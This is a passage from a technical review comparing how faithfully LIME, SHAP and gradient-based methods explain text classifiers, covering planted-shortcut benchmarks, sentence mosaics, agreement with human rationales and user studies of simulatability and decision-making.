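Dhaini and colleagues used the soft metrics alongside two others that measure the effect of removing important tokens. They explained an XLM-RoBERTa classifier's predictions on a full dataset of 2,000 film reviews. DeepLIFT, which computes attributions from the network's internal activations, was the most faithful overall, particularly on the soft metrics. SHAP, again run as PartitionExplainer, agreed best with the words people had marked, which is a measure of plausibility.

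DeepLIFT compares a text's activations with those of a reference input, which is often all zeros. If Dhaini and colleagues used such a reference, a test that erases parts of a token's representation may favour DeepLIFT, just as a test that deletes words may favour LIME. The studies also use different classifiers and datasets, so running both kinds of test on one classifier would show how much of the change in ranking comes from how words are removed.

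## What do tests with known answers and with people show?

LIME did slightly better than SHAP in some removal tests, but in others it did much worse than other methods. It is hard to tell which tests ranked the methods correctly, because nobody knew what a correct explanation of those classifiers would be. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building a classifier that relies on evidence they have chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues did so in 2016 with simple classifiers that used at most ten words in a review. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did the same with BERT and an LSTM in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021).

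### Planting a shortcut

The simplest of their shortcuts uses two tokens, "#0" and "#1", that appear nowhere in the original texts. To make a synthetic example, the experimenters copy a random text from the dataset, insert one of the tokens at a random position and set the label to match it. An unfavourable review is therefore labelled "positive" if "#1" is inserted. The synthetic examples make the dataset 20% larger, and a classifier trained on the mixture has to learn both the original task and the shortcut.

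Two other shortcuts need a pair of tokens. In the "token in context" version, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third invented token is also in the text. In the "ordered pair" version, the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and the one that comes first determines the label. For both, the experimenters also put single invented tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the label, so that one token alone is not evidence. Real shortcuts can be similar; some sentiment classifiers have learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where no single word is enough and the order matters.

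Bastings and colleagues then check that the classifier uses the shortcut. On new texts that all contain it, the classifier must be close to 100% accurate, and all of theirs scored at least 99.7%. A classifier trained only on the original data must do no better than guessing on the same texts. Theirs scored 50%, so ordinary words can't explain the near-perfect accuracy. Training on the mixed data lowered average accuracy on the original task by at most 0.6 percentage points.

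These checks are convincing for the single token but less so for the pairs. Every text in the synthetic test set contains the complete shortcut, so a classifier that looked only at "#0" or "#1" and ignored the context token would also score 100%. The single tokens in the training data discourage this, but a test on texts with only one token of the pair would have shown whether the classifier still did it. If it did, an explanation that left out the context token would be correct but still score lower.

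### How LIME and its rivals scored

Bastings and colleagues score each explanation by precision and rank. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that appear among the top k tokens, where k is one or two, depending on the shortcut. Rank is how far down the list a reader must go to find all the planted tokens. For an ordered pair with planted tokens "#0" and "#1", a ranking that begins "#1, brilliant, the, #0" has a precision of 0.5 and a rank of 4.

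They compared LIME with three gradient-based methods but did not test SHAP. A transformer or LSTM represents each token as a list of numbers, so these methods get a list of gradients for each token and have to reduce it to one number. The gradient norm treats this list as a vector and takes its length, which is never negative. "Gradient × input" multiplies each gradient by the corresponding number in the token's list and adds up the products, so the total can be negative.

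The table gives precision averaged over three datasets: short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments that may be toxic. LIME used 3,000 samples and replaced words with an unknown-word token. The figures for Integrated Gradients come from its best version for each network.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
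|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

LIME almost always finds a single planted token. When two are planted, it ranks an average of about 1.5 of them at the top. It is the only method that does reasonably well on both networks, but the gradient norm is clearly better for BERT, even though plain gradients did much worse than LIME in Zhou and Shah's removal test. Gradient results depend heavily on how each token's list of gradients is reduced to one number. Averaging the gradients instead of taking their norm lowers precision for single tokens in BERT from 0.99 to about 0.41. However, the norm has no sign, so it can't show which label a token favours.

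Some results on longer texts were worse than the averages suggest. For BERT and full film reviews, LIME's precision for a token in context was 0.77, but a reader would have had to go through an average of 97 ranked tokens to find both. LIME's users often see only ten words, so they would usually have missed the second token if it ranked below the top ten.

LIME's precision also depended on its settings. On the same reviews, it rose from 0.62 with 100 samples to 0.75 with 1,000, but only to 0.77 with 3,000. For BERT, precision averaged over all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut was 0.83 when LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.78 when it used the mask token and 0.76 when it deleted words, its default. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token works better because the classifier encounters it during fine-tuning, unlike the mask token. For the LSTM, deletion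 did just as well on average.

Redundancy between the shortcut and the rest of the review doesn't explain why LIME missed shortcut tokens. About half of the synthetic film reviews already had the label that the shortcut dictates, so deleting the shortcut might hardly change the score, and a faithful explanation could rank it low. But Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label. Each figure comes from a single trained classifier, though, so small differences between methods mean little.

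### Would LIME find a real shortcut as easily?

An invented token is unusually easy evidence to find because it determines the label completely, it appears at random and so isn't correlated with the words around it, and a token like "#1" is easy to spot in a heat-map. Real evidence rarely has these properties. A reviewer who dislikes a film may call it dull, overlong and badly acted, and the classifier may react a little to each criticism. LIME's precision already drops when the shortcut has two tokens instead of one, and nothing suggests that it would stop dropping with five.

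A method that misses a token that alone decides the label will probably miss subtler evidence too, so failing this test is more informative than passing it. Bastings and colleagues warn that results might differ for other shortcuts and networks.

Even an explanation with a perfect score leaves the reader to work out how the classifier uses the highlighted tokens. In the ordered-pair test, an ideal explanation highlights "#0" and "#1", but the heat-map doesn't show that their order matters. Shortcuts are also harder to recognise when they are real words rather than artificial tokens. In one film-review sentence, the token "eastwood" got the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from LIME and gradient × input, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier reacts to actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending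 on the method.

### Joining sentences from different classes

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) builds "mosaics" by joining ordinary texts instead of using invented tokens. Each mosaic contains two or four texts that the classifier labels correctly, in random order, with half from the class to be explained. For example, a mosaic for the positive label might contain two favourable and two unfavourable sentences. Evidence for the positive label should then lie in the favourable sentences and evidence against it in the unfavourable ones.

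The score is the share of the attributions that have the expected sign:

score = (positive attributions in target sentences + negative attributions in other sentences) / (all attributions)

Each attribution counts by its absolute value, divided by the length of the sentence. The published formula omits the absolute values that this requires. Random attributions score about 0.5.

Mariotti and colleagues explained three DistilBERT classifiers using 1,746 mosaics of film-review sentences, 7,014 mosaics of longer reviews and 1,202 mosaics of tweets that each express one of six emotions.

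| Method | Review sentences | Longer reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

The four other methods (DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and two that average or sum the gradients) scored about 0.5. Bastings and colleagues also got poor results for BERT when they averaged or summed gradients. The result for Gradient SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, is odd because the method averages gradients along the same kind of path as Integrated Gradients, with some noise added. The noise or the software could be at fault. We can't conclude anything from this result about KernelSHAP or PartitionExplainer, which work differently.

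Mosaics differ from the texts the classifiers were trained on, so Mariotti and colleagues ran several checks. An untrained network averaged 0.51 on the review sentences, while the trained one averaged 0.91. When they built a mosaic by repeating one sentence, the ranking of the sentence's words changed little with its position.

The test is weak because the right answer is known only for whole sentences. If "not bad film" were one of the positive sentences, its Shapley values of 0.3, 0 and 0 would get full marks. LIME's coefficients at the default bandwidth are +0.37, +0.07 and −0.14, so about three quarters of their total size has the expected sign. At an infinite bandwidth, the share is only 39%. The test would count the negative coefficient of "bad" as an error, although the word lowers the classifier's score whenever "not" is missing. A high test score is good evidence that a method can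 tell favourable passages from unfavourable ones, but the method may still choose the wrong words within them.

### Agreement with people

Many researchers instead use human rationales as the known answers and score an explanation by how well it matches them. As in the LIME-LLM comparison, this measures plausibility, and the planted shortcuts show that a plausible explanation can be far from faithful. If a classifier labels "a tedious film #1" positive because of "#1", a human annotator would still mark "tedious", so the correct explanation would get the lowest possible score. A method that highlighted strong sentiment words whatever the classifier did would score much higher. Agreement with people is evidence of faithfulness only if we already know that the classifier relies on the same words as they do.

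People also disagree with one another. In *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations* (El Zini, Mansour and colleagues, 2022), ten data scientists marked rationales in 1,973 sentences from film reviews, with more than one person reading each sentence. In 934 sentences (47%), no word was marked by everyone who read the sentence. The share is 45% after excluding the 82 sentences that the annotators thought impossible to explain from the words alone.

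El Zini and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and anchors, a method that looks for a set of words whose presence nearly guarantees the label. Anchors gave the most plausible explanations, meaning those that agreed best with the annotators. But when BERT was given only the words that each method had selected, it was about 93% accurate with LIME's words, 88% with SHAP's and 67% with those of anchors. Accuracy is not quite the right measure for this test, though, because a faithful rationale should reproduce the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

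### Five properties and three kinds of network

The most thorough comparison of this type is by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained a BERT classifier, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN) on sentence pairs, long film reviews and tweets, five times each with different random starts. They then measured five properties of each explanation method:

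- **Agreement with people** is the average precision of the ranking, a measure that is high if the words people marked come near the top.
- **Faithfulness** is the area under the curve of the classifier's performance as mask tokens replace 10%, 20% and so on of the tokens, most important first. Lower is better.
- **Confidence indication** measures how well someone could predict the classifier's confidence from the attributions alone.
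- **Rationale consistency** is high if two classifiers with similar internal activations on a text also get similar explanations.
- **Dataset consistency** is the same for two texts and one classifier.

The table below covers the first two properties. "Shapley sampling" estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the tokens, and "gradient norm" is the norm of the gradients multiplied by the token's embedding.

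| Network and method | Agreement, sentence pairs | Agreement, tweets | Faithfulness, sentence pairs | Faithfulness, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.716 | 56.1 | 53.0 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.465 | 0.745 | 48.1 | 42.2 |
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.624 | 0.774 | 37.1 | 37.0 |
| CNN, Shapley sampling | 0.471 | 0.789 | 51.8 | 64.7 |
| CNN, LIME | 0.466 | 0.737 | 56.2 | 65.8 |
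| CNN, gradient norm | 0.580 | 0.774 | 31.6 | 35.9 |
| LSTM, Shapley sampling | 0.396 | 0.605 | 51.1 | 54.0 |
| LSTM, LIME | 0.429 | 0.638 | 51.9 | 55.0 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.511 | 0.697 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| Random ranking | 0.297 | 0.573 | 56.1 | 56.5 |

The gradient norm is best in nearly every comparison. LIME and Shapley sampling agree with people better than a random ranking does, but on faithfulness they are often no better than random. For BERT on the long film reviews, the figures were 59 for LIME, 66 for Shapley sampling and 49 for a random ranking.

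These results contradict the removal tests in which LIME did best. The amount of computation may partly explain this. Atanasova and colleagues also tested occlusion, which replaces each token once and so needs about 20 to 30 runs for these short texts. In five of the six combinations of network and short texts, LIME used at most 1.4 times as much computation as occlusion, which suggests it used a few dozen samples instead of the default 5,000. The exception is BERT on tweets, where LIME used about 48 times as much computation as occlusion and came closest to the gradient norm. Computation can't be the whole explanation, because Shapley sampling used far more than occlusion throughout and did no better than LIME.

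LIME and Shapley sampling did better on the other three properties. Along with occlusion, they gave the best indication of the classifier's confidence. This is close to guaranteed for Shapley values, because they add up to the classifier's score minus the base value. LIME often did well on rationale consistency, though no method was best everywhere. Dataset consistency was low to moderate for all methods.

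Atanasova and colleagues base their conclusion that gradient-based methods are best overall partly on an average of all five properties. That average rewards a method for agreeing with people, although they say that such agreement need not mean an explanation is faithful. Their data support this warning, since BERT's explanations agreed best with people but the CNN had the best faithfulness scores for seven of the nine methods.

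The same study also tested explanations of untrained networks with random parameters. For the LSTM on sentence pairs, agreement between a simple gradient method's highlights and people's was 0.502 after training and 0.410 before it, while a random ranking scored 0.297. On long film reviews, the gradient method scored 0.108 after training and 0.106 before. An untrained network has learned nothing that could resemble a person's reasons, so much of this agreement must come from the words that the method tends to pick on any network. LIME was less prone to this. Its agreement on the sentence pairs was 0.429 for the trained LSTM and 0.309 for the untrained one, about the level of a random ranking.

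### Does a larger model reason more like a person?

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) measure how well explanations of much newer and larger classifiers agree with human judgement. Three machine-learning experts ranked the important words in 100 film reviews and 100 tweets. The table shows agreement on the film reviews for three of the five classifiers, from the smallest to the largest. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the tokens.

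| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.877 | 0.698 | 0.969 |
| SHAP | 0.414 | 0.435 | 0.663 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.643 | 0.274 | 0.198 |
| Attention weights | 0.166 | 0.146 | 0.065 |

Mersha and colleagues' own figures make it hard to treat the high scores as a sign that LIME is effective, as they do. If agreement rose because larger models use the same evidence as people, every faithful method should show the increase, but two of these methods show a decline. At least some of the methods must be describing the classifiers wrongly, and we can't tell which from their agreement with people.

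The level of agreement is also hard to compare between studies. For BERT on long film reviews, Atanasova and colleagues report an average precision of 0.127 for LIME, while Mersha and colleagues report 0.698 on a measure with the same name. Improvements in LIME can't explain a gap that large. The studies used different annotations and different rules for counting a match. One used existing marked passages, about 56 tokens per review, and the other asked experts to rank words. A score of 0.97 is therefore evidence about these 100 film reviews and this way of annotating them.

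### Can people predict what the classifier will do?

People can also use an explanation instead of judging it. If it helps them understand a classifier, they should get better at predicting the classifier's output, a property called simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took a second test with a different method and type of data. The whole group gave 2,166 answers about a sentiment classifier for film-review sentences and a classifier that predicts income from census data.

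In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new ones. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the new ones again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a text and the classifier's label for it, and predicted the label for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The classifier was right and wrong equally often in both tests, so participants could not succeed by giving the correct label each time.

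Participants were right about 63% of the time on text before seeing explanations. The table shows how their accuracy changed, with results from both tests combined. Anchors was described above. The prototype method shows a similar training example, and the decision-boundary method shows edits that would change the label. The composite method combines all four.

| Method | Change on text, percentage points | 95% interval | Change on census data |
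|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | ±9.6 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | ±9.4 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | ±9.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | ±13.3 | +5.3 |
| Composite | +3.8 | ±11.1 | +0.3 |

No method clearly helped with text, but the data don't establish that LIME works for tables and not for text. LIME's text result comes from 190 answers, and its interval runs from −8.6 to +10.6 points, so a useful improvement is still possible. Its results for tables and text differ by about 10 points, with an uncertainty of roughly 13. LIME's improvement on census data was the only one of the ten results to reach statistical significance (p = 0.014). If none of the methods worked, ten independent tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about 13% of the time.

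Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone, but practice could also have helped, because participants had already read the same examples and answered the same questions once. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much practice helped.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the classifier made its decision. LIME got the highest average rating on text, 4.8, despite its small effect. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Someone who chooses a method by asking users whether they like its heat-maps could easily pick one that doesn't help them predict the classifier's decisions.

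### A language model in place of the participants

Studies with people are slow and small, so some researchers now ask a large language model to predict the classifier's output from the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanation. This might happen with a sentiment classifier, because a good language model can label most reviews correctly by itself and an accurate classifier usually gives the same labels. The simulator would then score well with any heat map or none. Hase and Bansal's two precautions, a baseline without explanations and an equal number of right and wrong classifier predictions, should help here too.

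The same paper cites a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues that applied counterfactual prediction to text generation and found that explanations helped more with tasks that need a skill than with tasks that need knowledge. The benefit of explanations may therefore depend on the task.

### Better decisions or more trust?

Most people who see an explanation want to use the classifier to make a good decision, not to predict its output. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied such decisions on three datasets, using an AI system about as accurate as the participants. (This is Gagan Bansal, not the Mohit Bansal of the previous study.) The similar accuracy matters because earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. In that situation, anything that makes people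 follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it gives them no useful information.

Participants made better decisions with the AI's help, and a person and the AI together could be more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. If an explanation persuades someone to accept five more correct recommendations and five more wrong ones, they trust the AI more but are no more accurate. This is a bad result for a moderator or judge who is supposed to catch the classifier's errors.

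People have had more success at correcting classifiers. In the 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, workers improved the newsgroup classifier's accuracy on web pages by marking unsuitable words in LIME's explanations. Their task was easier in one respect, because they only had to notice that a word such as "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants had to work out how new wording would affect the classifier's output.

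### Why a null result is not a verdict on faithfulness

An accurate explanation can fail to help participants if it isn't about the question they have to answer. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. Participants who had seen explanations gave only 7 right answers out of 13. LIME had given five words small weights, all below 0.04. Those weights could have been exactly right about the effect of removing those words, but they contain no information about "devoid", which was not in the original text.

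The toy example has the same problem, even though it involves no new words. A participant who relied on the exact Shapley value of 0 for "bad" would wrongly predict that deleting the word changes nothing. Participants may also misread the numbers or forget them before the next round, and there may be too few participants to detect a real effect.

A positive result in a user study doesn't prove that explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose highlights only signal whether the classifier is right. These highlights would help people make better decisions without showing how the classifier made its prediction. Developers can use a user study to decide whether explanations are worth showing for a given task. To provide more evidence about faithfulness, the study would need a task that matches what the method measures. For LIME and SHAP, participants could predict how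 the score changes when particular words are hidden. If a large study of this kind found no benefit from the explanations, the result would be much harder to dismiss.
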